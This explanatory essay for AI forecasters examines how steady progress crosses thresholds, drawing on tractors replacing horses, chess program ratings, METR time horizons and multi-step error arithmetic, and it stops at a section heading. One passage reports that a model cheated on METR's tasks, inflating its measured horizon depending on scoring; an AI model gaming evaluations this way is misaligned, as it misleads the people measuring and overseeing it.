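# When steady progress produces a change in kind: historical cases for AI forecasters

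## What counts as a qualitative change, and what is only a higher score?

In 1910 American farms kept more than 24 million horses and mules, three or four to the average farm, although engineers had been improving engines for two centuries. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* recounts that by 1960 the tractor had finished spreading almost everywhere outside the deep South. Andy Jones used the episode as a warning about artificial intelligence in *Horses*, a five-minute talk posted in December 2025. He concluded that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly. By his reckoning, engines got 20% better every decade from 1700 onwards, which compounds to nearly fortyfold over two centuries, and for most of that time horses were unaffected.

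Most evidence about progress in AI, as with Jones's engines, consists of numbers that change fairly regularly for years, such as ratings, error rates and test scores. Sometimes further improvement means that machines begin to beat people or become good enough to put to use, but sometimes it means only a better score.

A *metric* is a number people use to track progress. A *threshold* is a level of performance at which something outside the metric changes: who wins, what the system is good for, or what it can do at all. *Scaling* means improving a system by making it larger or giving it more computing power or data, while keeping the same basic method. A *change of method* replaces the basic technique, as when neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting millions of internal numbers) took over from older statistical models.

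AI forecasters constantly quote the time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. It runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of any human length. The chance falls as the tasks get longer, and the model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it reaches 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model itself may finish them much faster. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of leading models doubles every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. This trend does not show when a model becomes useful, or better than a colleague, so forecasters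 have to identify those points by other means.

### Three kinds of threshold

The easiest threshold to picture is overtaking a rival. A year of ordinary improvement can take a chess program's rating from slightly below the world champion's to slightly above it, and from then on the program should win a match between them. The champion's rating is on the same scale, so everyone can see the threshold before the program reaches it.

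It is harder to predict when a technology will become good enough for a use, because the threshold depends on the job. Early petrol tractors ploughed very well. Ploughing took about 60% of the year's power in wheat growing, and farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for that, which a tractor could replace. They still needed their other horses, because the heavy, steel-wheeled tractors sat too low to work among growing corn or cotton. International Harvester's Farmall of 1925 was lighter, with high clearance and small front wheels, and it could cultivate as well as plough. According to White, tractors began to replace horses wholesale only after competitors had copied the Farmall and started adapting their implements to fit.

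Some programmers describe a similar moment with coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. Andrej Karpathy, once head of AI at Tesla, was sceptical of them in October 2025. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he came to think they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in February that the agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". This is one expert's impression of his own work, not a measurement, and he hedged it with "a number of asterisks". But whether a tool is good enough for a use depends partly on its users, so their testimony is some evidence.

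A system can also gain an ability it previously lacked. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts the standard example, three-digit addition. A language model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who had seen only the two smaller models would have had almost no trend to extend. Researchers disagree about whether such abilities arrive abruptly or only appear to under certain scoring methods.

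### Four things that look alike from a distance

If METR's doubling time of 130.8 days held through the autumn of 2025, the time horizon grew by a little under 40% in the two months between Karpathy's scepticism and his change of mind, as it would in any two months on that trend. In that case, the metric rose smoothly past a threshold at which his way of working changed suddenly.

A *discontinuity* is a jump in the metric itself, most naturally measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system beats the old record by 50, the jump is worth five years. Discontinuities and threshold crossings can each occur without the other. A five-year jump may leave a system still useless for every purpose people have in mind, while an ordinary annual gain may take another system past the champion.

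Jones's engines are a case of something else, a change of method behind a trend that looks smooth. The engines of the nineteenth century were steam engines, and the steam tractors that engineers built from the 1870s weighed over 30,000 pounds, sank into all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded. Manufacturers made fewer than 2,000 a year in the 1890s and about 4,000 a year in the decade after 1900. White judges that steam was clearly no candidate to replace the horse. The machine that did replace it ran on petrol, first went on sale in 1902, and within two decades had shrunk to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds at a price under $1,000. A forecaster who extrapolated "engines" in 1900 would have drawn one line through two technologies, and been right only because a different machine turned up to continue it. (Jones's dates are also too tight. He has 90% of American horses disappearing between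 1930 and 1950, which is hard to square with a history in which tractor production peaked only in 1951.)

The difference affects how far to trust a trend. A trend that rests on scaling continues as long as somebody pays for more computing power and data and the method keeps improving with them. If the trend rests on a succession of methods, it also needs the next invention. A trend that has already continued through several changes of method deserves more trust on this point than one that has continued through none.

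Last, the label can change while the system stays the same. In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the results: a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three robust. An announcement that a system has "reached" a level therefore calls for checking whether the system or the scoring rule changed.

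### What Anderson argued

People who say that more AI will be different AI usually draw on *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that ordinary matter obeys a few simple laws, but he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the belief that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy in which chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics, molecular biology obeys those of chemistry, and so on up to psychology and the social sciences. He argued that new properties appear at each level, and that understanding them takes new concepts and research as fundamental as any at the levels below.

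His first worked example compares increasingly heavy molecules. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to slip through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out some 30 billion times a second. Any state of the molecule that does not change in time must mix both orientations equally, so the state is symmetrical even though the pyramid is not. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still. In theory it must flip, but chemists had not observed it doing so at any measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and chemists treat its left- or right-handedness as fixed. The symmetrical law still holds for sugar, but it is no longer useful for describing the molecule.

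No step in that series is abrupt. Anderson did write about sharp change, but he was discussing phase transitions in very large collections of atoms, such as the onset of superconductivity, which become mathematically sharp in the limit of infinitely many particles. He did not turn this into a rule that growing systems change suddenly, and Krakauer and colleagues read him the same way. On their account, emergence can be gradual or abrupt, but it requires a new and shorter description that still predicts the system's behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts the behaviour of water from bulk properties without following each molecule.

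Anderson was also wary of applying the idea outside physics. He conceded in the essay that there may be no useful parallel between the simplest cases in physics and the truly complex ones in biology and culture. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) later warned enthusiasts against forcing such concepts together across subjects. A forecaster can safely learn from him that people can know the parts of a system thoroughly and still be unable to work out what a great many of them will do together. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before they explained superconductivity.

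"More Is Different", Philip Anderson's 1972 paper, ends with an exchange in which Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies, "Yes, they have more money." Arguments about AI benchmarks tend to involve the same disagreement, with one side seeing a change in kind and the other seeing only a higher score.

### Steinhardt's version for machine learning

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued that an increase in scale can produce a qualitative change. He called any such change "emergence" and used "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. Uranium is a sharp case, since a small amount does nothing special but a large amount at sufficient density starts a nuclear reaction. Specialisation of labour is a gradual one. Nearly everybody in a small population has to farm or hunt, and more people can do other work as the population grows larger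 and denser.

Steinhardt then offered four episodes from his own field. Cheap storage made learning from large bodies of data practical by the 1990s, and faster hardware made deep neural networks practical by about 2015. Around 2020 the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them for it. In 2021 researchers described "grokking" in networks trained on certain artificial logic and mathematics problems. The networks had learned their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but kept failing new examples until about 100,000 steps. By a million steps they got nearly all the new examples right. Steinhardt noticed that the dates were getting closer together and inferred that trends would break more and more often, and that pure trend extrapolation was to that extent self-defeating.

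The four cases are of different kinds. In the storage and hardware episodes, cheaper resources made a change of method affordable. Few-shot learning is an ability that was previously absent. Grokking happens within the training of a single network and has little direct bearing on what the next generation of models will do.

Steinhardt also picked these four examples in hindsight. He raised this objection himself, admitting that it was hard to tell the start of a trend from cases cherry-picked to tell a story, though he offered to bet that more transitions would come. To check, he looked at other sciences and found emergence nearly everywhere, especially in biology. A gecko's grip depends on structures too complex to build from a few molecules, and even a fruit fly's eyes, which are close to the minimum for detecting objects, need 16,000 cells. These examples changed his views about as much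 as the machine-learning cases had. They probably should have changed them less, because both sets of examples leave out the cases where an increase in quantity produced no qualitative change.

Steinhardt wanted forecasters to rely more on philosophical reasoning alongside trends. One reader objected that he had shown at most that phase transitions are hard to predict, and had given no evidence that philosophy predicts them any better. Steinhardt answered that he wasn't claiming it does, but that he would like machine-learning researchers to move from a mix of 95% data and 5% philosophy to something nearer half and half. His examples do establish that scale can bring new behaviour in machine learning, but they don't show how often this happens, which a forecaster needs to know.

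### Human parity

More announcements concern equality with humans than any other threshold. *Human parity* means that a system equals humans on a stated test, under stated conditions. A claim of parity has no definite meaning until someone specifies the humans, the test and the conditions.

METR is unusually open about all of these. Its human times come mainly from skilled contractors who average about five years of relevant experience. They are new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time, so a model can match the newcomer and still lag behind a colleague who knows the code. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were completed successfully. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, AI agents performed substantially worse. The contractors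 generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR includes only their successful attempts in the average.

A 50% time horizon can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. "As good as a human at two-hour tasks" describes these results poorly.

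### Two questions for a forecaster

Whether a metric will keep rising is a separate question from whether anything changes when it does. Fitting a trend is a reasonable way to answer the first question, but not a safe one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the best time horizon at the end of 2026. The doubling rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster allowed for a possible acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, one doubling below the median with ten months left. A metric can also become unreliable while progress continues. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take humans that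 long.

Whether a higher score produces a qualitative change depends on rivals, jobs and users, which the curve doesn't measure. Jones, who works at Anthropic, was one of a few experienced employees who answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. In December 2024 the company's model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions that had come to Jones were gone, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month, so even the size of the old job was a poor guide to how much Claude would be used. The steam tractor, by contrast, had impressive horsepower from the start, and a forecaster who tracked horsepower would have seen it rise for decades while farmers kept using horses.

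## How can a steady trend produce a sudden change?

American farmers kept their horses through many decades of better engines, then gave up nearly all of them. At least four mechanisms can produce this pattern without a jump in the metric. A machine can overtake a rival that isn't improving, a long task can fail if any one step fails, a job can be out of reach until a machine gains one missing ability, and buyers can switch when the new option becomes better value. These mechanisms work at very different speeds, and a forecaster has to measure different things to predict each one.

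### Contests

In chess, an Elo rating measures playing strength. When one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw a half) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Suppose a program starts 800 points behind a champion whose strength never changes, and gains exactly 50 points a year.

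| Year | Program's rating lead | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −600 | 3% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |

The program's score rises by two percentage points in the first four years and by 26 in the four years before it draws level. A short note on Jones's talk, jzhao.xyz's *step changes from steady progress*, points out that people get used to the long flat stretch and assume they have just as long left, when only the short crossing remains.

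The change is still slow when measured by single games. A player needs a lead of about 382 points for an expected score of 90%, so going from 90% for the champion to 90% for the program takes about 763 points, or just over 15 years at this pace. The change is much faster in long matches. A player with a 50-point lead scores only 57% per game, but would win a 100-game match about nine times in ten if no game were a draw. A gain of 100 points, which takes two years, therefore moves the program from losing nine in ten such matches to winning nine in ten. How sudden the change looks depends partly on how many games decide the contest.

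### Chains of steps

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody can repair an error, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. For 50 steps, that is about 0.5% when p is 0.90, 60% when p is 0.99 and 95% when p is 0.999.

Now suppose the error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. Over four years, the score on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, 97.5%, 98.8% and 99.4%, so progress seems to be running out. Success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task that a system completes with probability s. That length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the probability of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, it is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Some researchers use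 the same arithmetic to argue that language models' new abilities only appear to be sudden.

Real systems break the formula's assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them fell below 50% for the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy on later turns dropped even when the researchers supplied a record free of mistakes, so p^n was too optimistic. When they planted mistakes in the record, the models made more of their own, though models that reason in writing before they answer largely escaped this. (Where one error ruins the task, further errors hardly matter. They matter a lot where a system might have recovered.)

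When success on one step is correlated with success on the others, p^n can also be far too low. In the extreme case, a system either understands a job and gets every step right or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, so the job succeeds with probability p however many steps it has. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs that involved calling software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single jobs, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on the 20-job chains. It passed 72.7% of them, even though they included two chains that no model ever completed. Without those two, the predicted pass rate for all 19 models together was 41%, and the observed rate was 74%. Some of the gap is an artefact, because the grader did not recheck every intermediate job in a chain. But models that succeeded at the early jobs also tended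 to succeed at the later ones.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would need. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. The length of task it can do 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can do half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a larger drop than Ord's rule gives.

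In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate fell as tasks got longer. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time in half the tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Average success is 48% at 50 steps and 45% at 100, whereas a single constant failure rate would have predicted 23% at 100 (48% squared). The overall failure rate falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by step 50, even though the rate within each task stays constant.

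Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations, though repeated runs of the same task can help. In METR's older data, repeated runs by five leading models agreed more than a falling failure rate would allow. That result depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. The dispute matters to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a minute and three-quarters if the failure rate is constant, but about six seconds on the curve Ord now leans towards.

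Error correction changes the sums most of all. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for the same step again and again until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k)

If the model is right 90% of the time on each step and an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, each step succeeds 99.86% of the time, and success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 93% with no improvement in the model. The team used fairly small models and put each move to a vote among several separate calls. This solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without an error. Somebody had to divide the task into steps beforehand, and voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the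 same mistake. Voting also has its own threshold, because when the right answer is less likely than its rival, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. A modest improvement from 45% to 55% per step can therefore turn a useless procedure into one that works on tasks of almost any length.

### Missing components

A chain repeats much the same kind of step many times. Other jobs need several different abilities, and the slowest to arrive determines when the job becomes possible. If ability i becomes good enough at time t_i, the job becomes possible at

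T = max(t_1, t_2, …, t_m)

Suppose a machine needs three abilities to do a job, and each must reach 100 on some scale. They stand at 70, 40 and 20 today, and each gains 10 points a year. They will reach 100 after three, six and eight years, so the machine won't be able to do the job until year eight. Someone who checks only whether machines can do the job will see no progress until then. The average of the three abilities passes 100 before the end of year six, so a forecaster who relies on it will predict the change more than two years too early.

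The same thing happens with probabilities. If a job needs three abilities that work 95%, 95% and 5% of the time, it succeeds about 4.5% of the time. Perfecting the two good ones raises that only to 5%, but bringing the bad one up to 95% raises it to about 86%.

The petrol tractor fits this pattern well, because it could plough years before it could cultivate growing corn. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* attributes the delay in adoption mainly to this limitation. Tractors spread rapidly in the narrow uses that suited them, but not beyond them until the design became more general.

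AI agents show something similar on a smaller scale. Wan and colleagues looked at failures on the long chains, again excluding the two that no model completed. In 77% of these failures, the agent had done all the work correctly but returned a final answer that the grader rejected, for example because a field was missing. Better work on the earlier jobs could not have saved those runs. However, nearly all of them came from two of the nine chains, so whatever was missing was specific to certain jobs.

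Forecasters can track a rating gap or a step error rate, but here they first need a complete list of what the job requires. They often can't write that list until the other abilities are in place and somebody tries the job.

### Price and quality crossings

People also switch when the new option becomes better value, and this can happen while the quality and cost of both options change smoothly. Say that a year's farm work with horses costs F_h for feed and upkeep plus L_h hours of labour at wage w, and that the tractor's figures are F_t and L_t. If the tractor costs more to own but saves labour, it becomes cheaper once the wage passes

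w* = (F_t − F_h) / (L_h − L_t)

In an invented example, a farmer's horses cost $400 a year and take 1,000 hours of labor, while a tractor costs $600 and takes 500 hours. Including wages, they cost the same at 40 cents an hour. At 35 cents the horses are cheaper by $25 a year, and at 45 cents the tractor is cheaper by the same amount. That ten-cent rise in wages reverses the farmer's choice even if the tractor hasn't improved.

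This is close to what economists think happened. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, attribute the tractor's slow spread partly to its continuing improvement but more to wages, because horses became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. According to Stokey (2018), tractor prices fell sharply early on without bringing wide adoption, while wages stayed about level until 1930, slipped a little, and then climbed steeply in the 1940s. A forecaster would therefore have needed to track wages as well as tractors.

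Steady improvement in a technology produces a sudden switch only if it becomes worth adopting for most users at about the same time, which did not happen with tractors. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some jobs. Yet many southern growers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco still kept mules in the late 1950s, because labour was cheap and they could not afford a tractor and its implements unless they also did paid work for neighbours.

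Existing equipment slows the change too. A farmer who already owns a healthy horse compares the full price of a tractor with the cost of hay. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* treats the switch to tractors as a question of when to replace capital, and on that view the shift was far quicker than historians had generally thought. Census figures in the US Department of Agriculture's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* show about 1.2 million young horses on farms born in 1919 and fewer than half a million born in 1929, a fall of 59%. The total number of horses on farms fell by 32% in that decade. The drop in foals showed that farmers had largely stopped replacing their horses well before the horses were gone.

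### Do horses, chess and office questions fit?

Jones's talk, which he gave in the summer of 2025, applies one pattern to three cases: progress was steady and equivalence was sudden.

According to the talk, chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who won nine games in ten against them was losing nine in ten a decade later. These figures are inconsistent. At 50 points a year, programs gain 500 points in ten years, which lowers the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19% if the two sides are evenly matched halfway through. Falling from 90% to 10% in ten years would require a gain of about 76 points a year, and historical chess ratings can show whether programs ever improved that fast. The error does little harm to the argument, because a fall from 81% to 19% in ten years is still drastic, and the Elo formula shows why steady progress would produce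 it.

The horses are a weaker case. Jones says 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives 25.2 million horses and mules on farms in 1920, 18.9 million in 1930, 13.9 million in 1940, 7.6 million in 1950 and just under 3 million in 1959. The total therefore fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, as did the number of horses alone. The total fell by nearly 90% only over the longer period from 1920 to 1959.

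The number of horses and mules on farms fell fairly steadily. Farms lost 5 to 6.3 million of them in each of the three decades after 1920, and almost 5 million more by 1959. Csorba describes the decline as accelerating, with a 44% fall in the first 20 years, 46% in the next ten and 57% in the eight after that. Both descriptions are correct, because a roughly constant loss is a growing share of a shrinking herd. By 1954, farms had 4.1 million horses and mules and 4.69 million tractors, up from about 246,000 tractors in 1920, according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026).

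At Jones's rate of 20% per decade, engines improve by 44% in 20 years, and an engine half as good as a horse takes about 76 years to become twice as good. Engines improving at that rate could have replaced almost all horses in two decades only if nearly every owner had been waiting for about the same small improvement, and the southern cotton growers show that they weren't.

Steam engines, lorries and tractors also don't belong on one trend for this purpose, because whether a horse kept its job depended more on weight, clearance, wages and the kind of work than on horsepower. Horses in towns lost their jobs first. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) counts 3.2 million horses off the farm in 1910 and 1.7 million in 1920, while the number on farms hardly changed. The petrol engine crossed one threshold for street work and others for farm work over the following 40 years. Before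 tractors replaced them, the number of horses and mules on American farms had grown from 4.3 million in 1840 to nearly six times that by 1920.

Jones's own work is the best example of a fast change, but it offers the least evidence of a steady trend behind it. His chart counts the questions that people and Claude answered each month at Anthropic. The number answered by people declines gradually, while Claude's climbs steeply from October 2024 and passes it by early 2025. But the chart doesn't measure how good Claude's answers were in the months before, so it doesn't show the smooth progress that supposedly led to the switch.

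Replacement was also likely to be faster in the office than in most places. The users all worked for the company that makes Claude, they needed much the same service, and they had no existing investment to use up first, as farmers did with healthy horses. Jones is right that steady improvement can go on for a long time with little visible effect on the people or animals it will replace. His talk gives much less support to the idea that replacement will be quick once it starts. It took about six months in one office and about 40 years on American farms, and a forecaster who looked only at engine progress could not have known which to expect.

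## How did chess programs pass the best human players?

By the 1980s, the ratings of chess programs were rising towards the world champion's at a fairly regular pace. The earliest well-known forecast was made without such a record to extrapolate from.

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. They made the prediction at a meeting of operations researchers and published it the next year, as Simon (1998) recalled in an email. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their reasoning, which was based on how fast the field as a whole was moving. Computers were designing electric motors, composing music and playing "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. A computer first beat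 the world champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the prediction.

The chess program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote around 1957 supposedly had a rating of about 800, a beginner's level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traces the figure to a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and mentions another unsourced chart that puts a machine above 1,000 by about 1950. If 800 is roughly right, programs needed to gain about 190 points a year to reach even 2,700 by the deadline. They gained an average of 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006.

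### Why faster computers played better chess

A chess program needs to judge positions and look ahead, and Regan describes how it does both in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. It scores a position by counting a pawn as 100, a knight or bishop as 300 to 350, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000, then adjusting for factors such as the king's safety and the pieces' freedom to move. This score alone doesn't account for what happens next, such as the loss of the queen on the following move. The program therefore also tries every legal move, every reply and so on to a set depth, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move.

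Programmers call one move by one side a ply. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so a naive search takes 30 to 40 times as long for each extra ply. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of that work by skipping the remaining replies to a move once the program finds one that refutes it. At best, this reduces the multiplier to the square root of the number of legal moves, or about six. A computer six times as fast can therefore look one ply further in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, programs gain a ply about every five years.

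Ken Thompson measured how much a chess program gains from searching one ply deeper by making Belle, then the computer champion, play itself at different depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes the experiments. In 1982, Thompson ran five 20-game matches between versions one ply apart, from three plies against four up to seven against eight. The deeper side gained an average of 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of diminishing returns. In 1983, he and Joe Condon played all the versions from four to nine plies against one another, again with 20 games per match, for a total of 300. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with a hint that it shrank from six plies onwards. At about one extra ply every five years, these results imply a gain of 42 to 48 points a year from faster hardware alone.

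The four-ply Belle beat the three-ply version by 16 points to 4, which suggests a lead of about 240 rating points, but with only 20 games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90 points to more than 600. Heinz judged that none of the early experiments had enough games to measure the gain reliably, and put the minimum at 1,000 per match. He then ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6 at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As depth increased, the deeper side won less often and drew more often, so returns did diminish. By then it was 2000, a computer had already beaten the champion, and Thompson's straight line had been accurate enough up to that level.

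### Forecasts on the way up

David Levy, a Scottish International Master with a rating of 2380, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. Regan's paper names only Newell as taking the other side of the bet, while Regan's slides, *Chess and Informatics*, name Newell and John McCarthy, another founder of AI, and put the stake at $1,000. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5, but he lost one game, the first any computer had won against a master. Eleven years later, the machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0. The people who bet against Levy had chosen a much lower threshold than Newell and Simon's, and their forecast was too early by about one decade instead of three.

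In 1990, when the best chess programs were only a few hundred rating points behind the best human players, experts still disagreed about whether deeper search would close the gap. Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon University had played 1,056 games between versions of its machine HiTech and Lotech, a variant with less chess knowledge in its evaluation. The team concluded that searching deeper without adding knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". This was a limit claim, meaning a claim that more of the same cannot produce a given ability. The experiment gave it weak support. In Heinz's summary, Lotech gained 232 rating points per extra ply of search and HiTech gained 195, so the program with less knowledge improved faster with depth, though the difference may not be meaningful with only 16 games per match.

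Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other builders of Deep Thought projected in the same year that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines searched beyond 30 plies, would reach a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, fell between the two forecasts. Regan cites a later chart by Moravec that places it at 13 plies and a rating of only 2700 to 2750.

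Hsu's team therefore predicted a rating several hundred points too high but was right about the champion. The claim Berliner's team made was never tested as stated, because programmers kept improving the evaluation while the search got deeper, but it would still have misled anyone who used it to predict who would win. Thompson made the best forecast of the depth required. He later recalled working out roughly, in the early 1980s, that 12 or 13 plies would make a program world class.

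### The rating record

The longest consistent series of chess program ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another on standard hardware at tournament speed. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) also uses this series. The table gives the top program's rating at the end of each year, except that the 2020 figure is from July and the 1957 figure predates the association's list.

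| Year | Top program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 (poorly sourced) |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 |
| 2020 | Stockfish | 3558 |
| 2023 | Lc0 | 3586 |

From 1984 to 2007, the top rating among chess programs rose by an average of 57 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for discontinuities between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress. Another AI Impacts study estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 1957 to 2006, although the start date depends on an unsourced number from Moravec.

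Jones's story of the grandmaster requires programs to gain 76 points a year for a decade. The top rating on the list rose that fast over only one ten-year period, from 2460 in 1998 to 3238 in 2008. A player at Kasparov's best rating, 2851, would have expected to score 90% against the top program in 1998 and 10% in 2008. This matches the decade Jones describes, but more than a third of the gain came in a single year.

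The Swedish list closed at the end of 2023. Pohl (2026) rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 on 27 November 2026, and the newest development version at 3920. Pohl calls these numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because no human results went into them. Most of the apparent rise since 2023 comes from the change of scale, since Stockfish 16 is rated 3811 on Pohl's list and was rated 3582 on the Swedish one. An engine called Reckless is rated 4101 in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, but that list is for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions.

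### 1997 or 2006?

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. The result made news around the world, but it is weak evidence about who was stronger. A score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, and six games are too few to establish a lead that small. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version by 4 to 2 in 1996, so he was ahead over the 12 games. Regan also used the quality of the moves to estimate Deep Blue's rating at 2915 in the 1996 match and 2850 in the 1997 match, give or take about 200 points.

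Deep Blue was also a single machine with custom chess hardware, and IBM retired it. The best program on the Swedish list that year was more than 400 points below Kasparov's peak. Programs on ordinary computers matched the best human players a few years later. Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and in 2003 Kasparov drew with both Deep Junior and Fritz. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, who was world champion, 4–2. That year Rybka's rating of 2902 also passed Kasparov's peak of 2851.

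*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossing in 2005, with Shredder 9. Shredder was still 43 points below Kasparov's peak on the Swedish list at the end of that year, so this date assumes a human rating slightly below that peak. The date does fit the results at Bilbao, where three programs scored 8 points out of 12 against human opponents that year. The exact year is uncertain because the Swedish testers tied their scale to human ratings with games played up to 2000, and an error of 100 points in that link would move the crossing by nearly two years.

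AI Impacts dates the point when chess programs passed the best human players to 1997 in one study and 2006 in the other. A machine first beat the world champion in 1997. From about 2006, anyone with a laptop could have a program stronger than any human player, which changed the daily life of chess players more than the 1997 win did. By 2009 a phone was enough, and Pocket Fritz scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against human players.

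### Hardware, software and the jump of 2008

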